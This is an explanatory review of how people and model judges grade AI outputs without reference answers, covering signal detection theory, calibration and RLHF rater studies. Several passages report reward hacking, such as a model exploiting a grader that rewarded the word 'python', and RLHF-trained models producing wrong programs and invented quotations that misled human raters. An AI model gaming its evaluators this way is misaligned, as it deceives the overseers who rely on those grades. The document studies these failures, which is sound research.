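# Judging AI outputs when the evaluator has never seen an authentic example

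## What it means to judge without a genuine example

People and AI models grade very large numbers of AI outputs, such as answers to questions, summaries, translations and computer code. Companies use the grades to decide which system to release, and newer systems learn from them. Grading is fairly easy when the evaluator (the person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable) can compare the output with an authentic example, meaning one that someone has established on independent grounds to be genuine or correct, but often the evaluator has no such example.

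Suppose an AI system is asked a bookkeeping question. Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. What should her accounts for 2023 show under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases? The system replies with a page of working and a figure. The grader has no answer key and has never seen a correct answer to a question of this kind. An answer of $3,000 would look sensible because Abigail paid that amount during the year, and so would $10,500 because it is half the total for a two-year lease, but both are wrong.

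The question about Abigail's telephone lease comes from *No Free Labels* (2025), by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, for which financial professionals wrote test questions with worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The worked answer here is a rent expense of $7,875 for 2023. Telephones count as low-value items, so Abigail may spread the rent evenly at $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023. She has paid only $3,000 of the $7,875, so the accounts also show $4,875 as an expense still owed. Someone who knows the rule can check this in a couple of minutes, but someone who doesn't can judge only the tone and layout. The study's graders had the expert answer in front of them, and their written guidelines still warned them to expect "confident wrong answers".

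### Three degrees of lack

In the mildest case, the evaluator lacks only a reference, which is an authentic example, a correct answer or a source text to compare with the output. A maths teacher who has left the answer key at home has no reference, but she has marked hundreds of such papers and can work out the answers herself. *From Text to Voice* (2026) notes that companies running AI systems for customers are often in her position. The study had model judges score tool calls, the structured requests a language model uses to operate another program, both with and without the correct call in view. All three models gave higher scores without it. The study suggests, tentatively, that judges who can see the correct call mark down harmless departures from it, so the gap alone doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

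A shop assistant who takes a banknote from a country whose money he has never handled has a worse problem, because the whole class is unfamiliar to him. Genuine notes exist, and a bank could show him one, but until it does, he doesn't know how the paper should feel or how much genuine notes vary. The bookkeeping grader has the same problem.

It is hard to be sure that a model judge has never seen a genuine example, because language models have read so much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in training, reports a test of whether models had already seen a public set of maths problems. Given 60% of each problem, one Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) reconstructed 54.6% of the set, while a Llama model (from Meta) reconstructed 3.8%. The Qwen model had very probably seen the problems before.

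The lack of examples is most severe for an unprecedented class, one with no known genuine members. If someone offers a newspaper a photograph of a living animal that no one has ever recorded, the picture editor has no verified photograph to compare it with. New research ideas come close to this. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas without knowing which system had produced each one. Their scores correlated at 0.57 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they agreed least on whether an idea was sound. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen by coin flip.

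Neither study is a pure case, since the experts had already read plenty of good research. In both studies a model judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, or somewhat better, but this doesn't show that the judge was accurate. The agreement would be the same even if all of them were wrong about which ideas would work. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right verdicts, which is also why most experiments study a missing reference and very few study an unprecedented class.

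### Authentic or correct

People often confuse whether something is genuine with whether it is correct or good. It is genuine if the person, machine or process that supposedly made it really did. A genuine letter from a bank can state the wrong balance, and a forged degree certificate can list grades that its holder earned.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better and which model wrote which. For comparison, he asks who the president of the United States is, a question with a clear right answer. The question of authorship also has a right answer, but the poems may not reveal it, and there may be no single answer to which poem is better.

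People can easily mistake a check of an output's origin for a check of its content. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) looked at AI systems answering vague financial questions using a data tool. In exploratory runs, 31 of 35 misleading answers passed a simple check that every percentage came from the tool. So evidence about detecting forgeries bears directly on the question of origin, and only by analogy on whether an AI's answer is right.

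### How raters and model judges work, and where their errors go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores the quality of any answer with a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is attractive where "good" is hard to define, largely because nobody has to write an answer key.

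A model judge is a language model given a short prompt to grade another model's output, usually against written criteria. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied a reference answer, they told the judge that it was always correct and to begin by comparing the other answer with it. Without a reference, they told the judge to identify any mistakes and give a verdict. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and model labels consistent but biased.

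A consistent judge is easily mistaken for a good one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

When an evaluator's verdicts serve as rewards in training, the model learns from the wrong ones too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats labels from both people and models as error-prone, so some wrong solutions earn a reward and some right ones don't. The harm depends heavily on whether the errors form a pattern. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. This tolerance isn't universal, since a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another experiment, researchers built a grader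 that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its share of right answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

The flaw can arise without anyone planting it. One model judge tended to approve responses that consisted of a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became the words "Thought Process:".

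Training with no trusted reference can fail in the same way. A common workaround treats the model's own most frequent answer as the correct one. In one such run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. Lambert uses the term over-optimization for the general pattern, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, though. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

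### Four outcomes, two faults

A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a model judge against human graders on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions for which an official answer existed. The shares of all answers came out like this:

| | Humans found the answer correct | Humans found the answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted it | Correct acceptance: 61.2% | False acceptance: 0.9% |
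| Judge rejected it | False rejection: 10.8% | Correct rejection: 27.1% |

A false acceptance means passing a bad or forged item, and a false rejection means refusing a good or genuine one. In papers on AI grading, "false positive" mostly means a false acceptance. In anomaly detection, the "positive" is usually the suspicious item, so a "false positive" means the system has flagged a good one.

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 72%, because 72% of the answers were correct. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is about 0.74. The judge was strict, rejecting 15% of the good answers and accepting about 3% of the bad ones. According to the study, it sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the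 facts but underspecified. Other model judges are too lenient. On a maths test in Gupta and Joshi's review, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Poor discrimination and a badly set criterion are separate faults, and either can produce such figures. Discrimination is how well an evaluator separates good outputs from bad, wherever the pass mark is set. The criterion is the pass mark itself, the apparent quality an evaluator requires before accepting an output. Suppose one grader gives good answers 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 and bad answers 4, 5 or 6, but passes only a 9. She rejects most of the good answers even though her scores separate good from bad perfectly, and lowering the pass mark to 7 would eliminate her errors. A second grader gives good and bad answers alike anything from 5 to 8. No pass mark would eliminate his errors, because a high one makes him reject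 good answers and a low one makes him accept bad ones.

For decades, psychologists have measured people's ability to tell things apart separately from their tendency to favour one answer. *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality* does this for witnesses at police line-ups. Its measure of discrimination, d′, is zero when a witness cannot tell the culprit from the others at all. A second measure shows whether the witness tends to pick somebody or reject the whole line-up, and a witness with a poor memory may lean either way.

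Lacking authentic examples could plausibly damage either an evaluator's discrimination or his criterion. The shop assistant with the foreign banknote may not know which features forgers get wrong, so he is worse at telling forged notes from genuine ones. Or he may spot every irregularity but not know how many a genuine note normally has, so his criterion is a guess. The two faults need different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

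### Three remedies and two older fields

Calibration uses labelled cases to adjust an evaluator's scores or criterion. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends it for model judges in high-risk financial work. In a comparison protocol, the evaluator chooses between outputs instead of scoring one alone. Supplying a reference, or retrieving one from a collection (a reference set), gives the evaluator something trustworthy to compare with the output.

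Calibration and references both require someone to already know which cases are good. Comparison doesn't, so it is the only remedy always available for an unprecedented class of outputs. But if both answers about Abigail's telephones are wrong, a grader who correctly picks the better one will still pick a wrong answer.

Much of the best evidence on judgement comes from outside AI grading. Document examiners compare writing of doubtful authorship with writing whose author is known, and researchers can test them on samples whose origin the researchers know. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains how to score such yes-or-no decisions, for instance to find out whether experts outperform novices. *How to make better forensic decisions* treats the examiner's task as classification under uncertainty and describes how facts about a suspect's history can influence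 a judgement of whether two patterns match. In anomaly detection, programs flag items that depart from a model of what is normal. Benchmark builders know which items are normal and can give a program many normal examples, a few, or none, so these benchmarks come closer than most AI studies to varying the evaluator's access to genuine examples.

The analogy has weak points. Document examiners normally have known writing to compare against, and they ask who wrote something, whereas the question about Abigail's accounts is whether the figure is right. Also, one person's signatures vary within limits, but a good answer to an open question can take a form that no earlier answer took. An anomaly detector might well flag an original and valid proof but pass a wrong answer in the usual style.

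AI outputs also change in response to the evaluator because a model in training, unlike most forgers, gets a verdict after each of thousands of attempts. Even without such feedback, the task changes as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader working without references that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once stronger models were writing them.

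## What theory says thresholds, comparisons and references can add

Signal detection theory measures discrimination and the criterion separately from a single set of verdicts. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone. Later uses include lie detection, jury trials, factory inspection and medical diagnosis (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). With a few assumptions about a grader's scores, the theory also gives rough estimates of how much calibration, comparison and references could help her.

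### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that every item makes an impression of some strength on the evaluator. For someone grading accounting answers, the impression might be how convincing the working looks. Good answers look more convincing on average, but some good answers are clumsy and some bad ones are polished, so the two sets of impressions overlap. On a graph they form two bell curves, with the good answers on the right. The grader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold, called her criterion.

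The measure of discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). A researcher can't see the curves but can calculate d′ from the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of good items that the evaluator accepts, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad items that she accepts.

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

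The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 20% gives −0.84.

A grader who accepts 80% of good answers and 50% of bad ones has a d′ of 0.84 (0.84 − 0). Her manager complains about the bad answers, so she raises her standard until she accepts only 20% of them. She hasn't learned anything new about accounting, so her d′ is still 0.84, and by the formula she now accepts 50% of good answers. She rejects 30 more of every 100 bad answers, but also 30 more of every 100 good ones.

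The criterion has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

A value of 0 means the threshold is where the two curves cross. Negative values mean the evaluator is lenient and positive values mean it is strict, so this grader went from lenient (−0.42) to strict (+0.42).

Accuracy alone doesn't separate poor sensitivity from a biased threshold. In the teaching notes *Sensitivity and Bias*, Georgeson imagines doctors and a machine looking for tumours on X-rays. The doctors are right about 80% of the plates with tumours and 80% of those without. The machine detects 98% of the tumours but clears only 62% of the healthy plates, so it also averages 80%. Yet its sensitivity (d′) is 2.36, compared with 1.68 for the doctors. The machine reports tumours too readily, and by the same formulas a neutral threshold would raise its accuracy to 88%.

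Real radiologists had a similar problem. In 1949 the president of their North American society pointed out that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists then learned to check all the images leniently first and re-examine the suspicious ones strictly.

The formulas also distinguish between two model judges that both accepted about 85% of the good answers. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* had a d′ of about 2.9, while the lenient maths judge in Gupta and Joshi's review had a d′ of about 1.4 because it accepted a much larger share of the bad answers.

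### Why a new pass mark leaves discrimination alone

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the correct acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked good item scores higher than a randomly picked bad one. This area is 0.5 for an evaluator that cannot tell good items from bad and 1 for a perfect evaluator.

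Suppose three good answers score 9, 7 and 5, and three bad ones score 6, 4 and 3. The good answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.89. Calibrating the scores by halving them, squaring them or converting them into probabilities with any formula that keeps their order doesn't move the curve, because every threshold on the new scale accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old one. The good answer that scored 5 still ranks below the bad answer that scored 6, and correcting their order requires information that the scores don't contain.

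Calibration can still be very useful when the threshold is the problem. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged short German chat messages written by students or AI models. None of the four labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of its own messages. Its confidence ratings still separated human from AI messages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a better threshold would have caught many more AI messages.

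Someone has to know which way to move the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. Most models said yes too rarely. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with its yes and no answers, and shifted the activity along it. They then trained four models to imitate the shifted versions of themselves. The criterion moved, discrimination did not change significantly, and the area under the curve on five other benchmarks stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

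Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points where a model had started out too strict, but usually fell or stayed the same where it had started out too lenient. In a separate test, the researchers pushed five models towards action on five benchmarks, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, accuracy fell in only one.

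Labelled examples had a different effect when the same researchers used them for training. After training on the correct answers, the four models gained 17 to 24 points of accuracy on questions they had not seen, and their discrimination rose. Training on shuffled answers lowered accuracy. The gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks, so the models had probably learned cues specific to that kind of question. A study that reports better verdicts after "calibration" should therefore also report the area under the curve, because the evaluator may have learned something from the labels.

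Telling a model to be stricter seems mostly to move its threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of standing instruction. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the variation that other factors leave unexplained), the instructions had an effect of 0.29 on the criterion and 0.08 on discrimination. All 13 models refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusal than under instructions that stressed answering. Refusing a request isn't the same as rejecting an answer, and the three frontier models faced only about 30 requests each, but a model judge told to "be strict" will probably reject more good answers as well as more bad ones, with little change in how well it tells them apart.

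### Where the simple picture needs care

The rescaling argument assumes that the evaluator holds the threshold steady. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* explains that a drifting threshold makes measured discrimination too low, because the same item gets different verdicts at different times. If the threshold drifts with the same standard deviation as the impressions, a true d′ of 1 is measured as 0.71. Calibration that held the evaluator to one threshold would bring the measured value back to 1. It would also correct the underestimate that arises when a study pools verdicts from panel members who each use their own pass mark.

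The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns that detection experiments often break this assumption. Suppose bad answers have a spread of 1, good answers have a spread of 1.67, and the averages are 1.5 apart. A threshold at the average of the bad answers gives a d′ of 0.9, and one at the average of the good answers gives 1.5, although the evaluator discriminates equally well in both cases. The area under the ROC curve does not change with the threshold.

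Language models break the assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models each answer 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli measured evidence by the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer, and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. In every condition, the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones.

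Cacioli predicted that temperature would move only the criterion, because it divides all of a model's word scores by the same number, which looks like an order-preserving rescaling. The criterion did move, but the area under the curve also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures. This doesn't contradict the rescaling argument, because a different temperature produces different answers. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the larger area to a wider spread of probabilities, and the models' knowledge had not increased. The area under the curve depends on both the evaluator and the particular set of items, so it can rise because the items have become easier to sort.

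The same experiment shows that calibration error reveals little about discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. At a temperature of 1.0, a Llama model had a lower calibration error than a Mistral model, but Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminated better. That conclusion is shaky because it rests on a measure related to d′ whose value for Mistral depended heavily on how the analysis grouped the scores. By area under the curve, Llama discriminated better, at 0.773 to 0.713.

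### Choosing between two outputs

A comparison protocol removes the threshold. The evaluator sees one good item and one bad item and picks the one that makes the stronger impression. She is right when the good item's impression minus the bad item's is above zero. This difference averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of two independent impressions add. Her chance of choosing correctly is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share.

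An evaluator who judges items one at a time, with a neutral threshold, is right with probability Φ(d′/2). An evaluator who sees one item of each kind and chooses between them is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is higher unless d′ is zero.

| d′ | Judging one item at a time | Choosing between one good and one bad item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
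| 3 | 93% | 98% |

The evaluator's discrimination is the same in both columns. She does better when choosing between two items because she has two impressions and knows that exactly one item is good. An evaluator with a badly set threshold gains more from having a choice. Georgeson's imaginary machine, which was right about 80% of single plates, would pick out the plate with the tumour in 95% of pairs.

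The gain can also be larger when both outputs answer the same question. A grader who doesn't know how long a sound answer should be will misjudge both answers in the same direction, and comparing them cancels the error. If such shared errors make up half the variance in her impressions, her accuracy at a d′ of 1 is 84% instead of 76%. This helps someone who has never seen an authentic example, since her uncertainty about what is normal probably affects both answers alike. Comparison doesn't help an evaluator whose d′ is zero, even when the errors are shared.

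All these figures depend on one item in the pair being good. Stanislaw and Todorov define the task so that each trial contains exactly one true signal, but a pair of AI outputs may contain two good answers or none. Suppose a system answers 40% of questions correctly and produces two independent answers to each. Both are wrong 36% of the time, both are right 16% of the time, and 48% of the pairs contain one of each. A grader with a d′ of 1 picks a right answer 52% of the time, compared with 40% if she picked at random. Even a perfect grader would only reach 64%. It is also impossible to tell from her choices alone which winners came from pairs with no right answer.

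Adding more candidates doesn't solve the problem, and can hide it. When d′ is 1, a typical good answer scores 1 standard deviation above a typical bad answer, but the most convincing of ten bad answers scores about 1.5 above it on average. So the most convincing of ten bad answers will usually look better than a typical good one, and a grader who then checks whether it looks good enough will probably pass it.

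### What a feature is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature counts for or against an item being genuine. It is the share of genuine items that have the feature divided by the share of false items that have it. Ranking items by this ratio gives the best ROC curve possible from those features (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

Suppose the shop assistant with the foreign banknote notices a smudged seal. If 30% of genuine notes and 60% of forged ones have a smudged seal, the ratio is 0.5, so the smudge halves the odds that the note is genuine. If nine in ten notes are genuine, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and he should probably still take the note.

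But suppose he has only a police leaflet about forgeries and has never handled a genuine note. He knows that 60% of forgeries are smudged, but not that 30% of genuine notes are. For all he knows, the official printer is careless and 90% of genuine notes are smudged. A smudge would then be 1.5 times as likely on a genuine note as on a forgery, so it would be evidence that the note is real. Without the rate for genuine notes, he doesn't know how strong his evidence is, or even whether it suggests that the note is forged or genuine.

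An evaluator who has seen only genuine items is somewhat better off. He can flag whatever is rare among them, as anomaly detectors do, but he will miss a forgery whose features are all common.

Laubrock's main experiments show that a wrong guess about one side can make judgments worse than chance. Six families of open language models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. On the chats, most of the models that had gone through post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. But in this collection the AI messages relied more on verbs than the human ones did, so the models had the cues backwards, and several scored below chance. Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats, meaning it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than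 AI messages.

No order-preserving calibration can repair a negative d′. Reversing the scores would, but someone would need labelled cases of the right kind to know to do this. When Laubrock trained a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, its judgements of newspaper passages and textbook summaries improved, but its judgements of chats became inverted.

The proportion of genuine items affects only the threshold, not the likelihood ratio. If the share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds of AI authorship rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge multiplies its odds for every text by 16 and ranks the texts in the same order. Laubrock told the models that the share was either 20% or 80%. Before post-training, their odds changed by an average factor of about 1.2 to 4, depending on the model. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, changing their odds by factors from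 about 40 to more than 50,000. The criterion moved in the right direction in every case where it could move. Discrimination changed much less and in no consistent direction.

### What the input doesn't contain

If the input is the only link between an evaluator's verdict and the truth about an item, the verdict can't carry more information about the truth than the input does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For example, if a fraudster copies the wording of a genuine bank letter exactly, a judge who sees only the wording has a d′ of zero, regardless of the judge's skill or threshold. Phoning the bank helps because it adds input, which asking ten such judges doesn't do.

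Questions of correctness are a little different. A grader can check the proposed figure for Abigail's telephones using only the question and the text of IFRS 16, so a grader who doesn't know the standard lacks part of the necessary input.

However, a poor score doesn't prove that the input lacks the distinction. On Laubrock's chats, a simple word-counting program trained on labelled messages reached a d′ of 1.73. Probes, small classifiers that Laubrock trained to predict authorship from the language models' internal activity, reached a median of 1.35. The models' own answers ranged from −1.09 to +0.28. The information was in the text, and much of it remained in the models' internal activity, but their answers hardly used it or used it the wrong way round.

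Labelled examples can correct such a failure. When Laubrock placed 16 before each text, half human and half AI, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chats and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. Even with 16, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B stayed below chance on the chats, improving from −0.72 to −0.27. The examples supplied both sides of the likelihood ratio, and an evaluator facing an unprecedented class can't get both.

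Unlike a new threshold, a reference adds input about the item being judged. Extra input can't reduce the information available, but a judge may use it badly, as happened in some of the experiments with misleading references. How much a reference adds depends on the question. For the lease, the correct figure is almost enough to decide the answer. One genuine banknote adds much less, because it doesn't show the assistant how much genuine notes vary.

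In a simple model of how references help, forged notes differ from genuine ones in thickness by a fixed average amount, and the assistant judges a note by how far its thickness is from the average of his references. With one reference, his d′ is 71% of what it would be if he knew the true average for genuine notes. This rises to 89% with four references and 95% with nine. For n references the fraction is 1/√(1 + 1/n), so the first few add the most. All the references must come from the same class as the item being judged, or their average will be the wrong one.

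That benefit is hard to measure in an experiment. An evaluator with a reference is often deciding whether two things are the same or different, and *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* points out that d′ in such tasks depends on the rule the person follows. One rule is to classify each item separately and then check whether the labels match. Another is to respond directly to the size of the difference, as the shop assistant does. The same answers yield a different d′ under each rule, so a study that compares d′ with and without a reference has to state which rule it assumed.

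## Experiments on people rating AI outputs unaided

People can rate AI outputs quite well without an answer key if they have the skill and time to work out the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in maths and English. The students judged AI answers to competition maths problems, drawn from a pool of 40, half of them wrong. Some answers came with the AI's working and others without. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers shown without working, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming a neutral pass mark, that is a d′ of about 2.

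Showing the working didn't help. Accuracy with it was 80.9%, a difference of four judgements out of 152, which could easily be chance. These students had the mildest gap in knowledge, since they knew this kind of problem and lacked only the answer. Most experiments on human raters test the same gap. Raters do much worse when they have too little time, are shown a persuasive wrong answer, or don't know the subject.

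### Little time and persuasive wrong answers

The best-known experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model to please raters makes its mistakes harder to catch. People judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

One task was reading comprehension. A model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much to read carefully in that time. The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases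 but couldn't see the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The programmers and the readers had all practised on ten examples, and Wen and colleagues had dropped the weakest or most careless people. Raters earned more for a right verdict than for a wrong one. They knew this type of output well, but the programmers didn't have the answer to the item they were judging, and the readers had a source text but not enough time to use it properly.

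| Task and reward used in training | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False acceptances, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Even before RLHF, the readers were only a little better than a coin flip, and in one case they were worse than a coin flip afterwards.

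The programmers became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their rate of wrong verdicts by 14.4, while the share of right programs barely changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If the programmers had only become more lenient, they would have approved more of the right programs too. Laziness doesn't explain the change either, because they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

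The raters' comments and test cases suggest how they missed errors in the programs. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. It learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. In the reading task, the quotations the trained model invented were more convincing, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

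Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. False acceptances rose much less with this reward, so the flawed reward probably caused most of the original increase.

### A dispute over the training

The models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, were small and are now old. More seriously, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code intending to build on the work and found that the reading model had hardly any chance to learn to answer correctly (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

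The code cut each passage to about a tenth of the average length before the model saw it. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

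They then supplied full passages to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed near 50%. In another run they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended partly on the old model or its prompts, as well as on the missing text.

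Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters are short of time and can't check long articles either. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions the cuts and presents its training as standard practice. They seem right, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would give it the story.

The replication is only partial, though. It covers one of the three training set-ups and no human raters. In the programming set-up, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is less drastic, and nobody has repeated that training with the problem fixed. The criticism also doesn't change the raters' verdicts. People with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of those wrong answers. But it is now unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces answers like that.

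Zhu and colleagues found some evidence on this in models whose training isn't subject to Chandna and colleagues' criticisms. They followed two openly released models through training, using three commercial models as stand-ins for human raters. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that a rater had accepted when it saw only the answer. When the raters also saw the working of one model, Tülu 3.1 8B, they caught 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% after it. Across seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the more accurate ones tended to make errors that were harder to catch. This is consistent with the human experiment, but model judges make errors of their own, and Zhu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between model and human raters (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5).

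### What an overall score misses

RLHF usually relies on an overall preference, so it matters which faults that preference reflects. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with human-written versions. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind lowered the overall score.

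Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and distortions of the request lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest kinds.

A second experiment suggests that raters give factual errors little weight mostly because they don't notice them, rather than because they don't mind them. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, then carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

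| Hidden instruction | Texts in which workers marked a factual error | Texts in which the experts marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet with ordinary outputs they reported about a fifth as many errors as the experts did. They also ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the experts. If the experts' ranking is right, tone misled the workers, much as vocabulary misled some of Laubrock's language models. That ranking is uncertain because the experts checked only about 60 texts in each tone, but the gap between the workers' and experts' error counts is much too large to be due to chance.

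Time probably matters here too. The workers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of texts, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent a little under three minutes on each pair. They knew what a summary or a recipe should look like, so the experiment tests how people judge texts without the correct answer, though they could have looked up many of the facts.

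The workers also didn't favour the human-written texts, giving them middling overall scores. They marked factual errors in 8.3% of these texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models. Some of those errors may have been real. Either way, someone who had never seen a good summary of an article wouldn't have learned from these scores that the professional summary was the one to imitate.

Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive a text seemed and its overall score. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. But a reward model trained on such scores can't separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

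### Trusting a confident opening

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou isolated the effect of tone by removing the answer. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people fluent in that language and English did the task in both.

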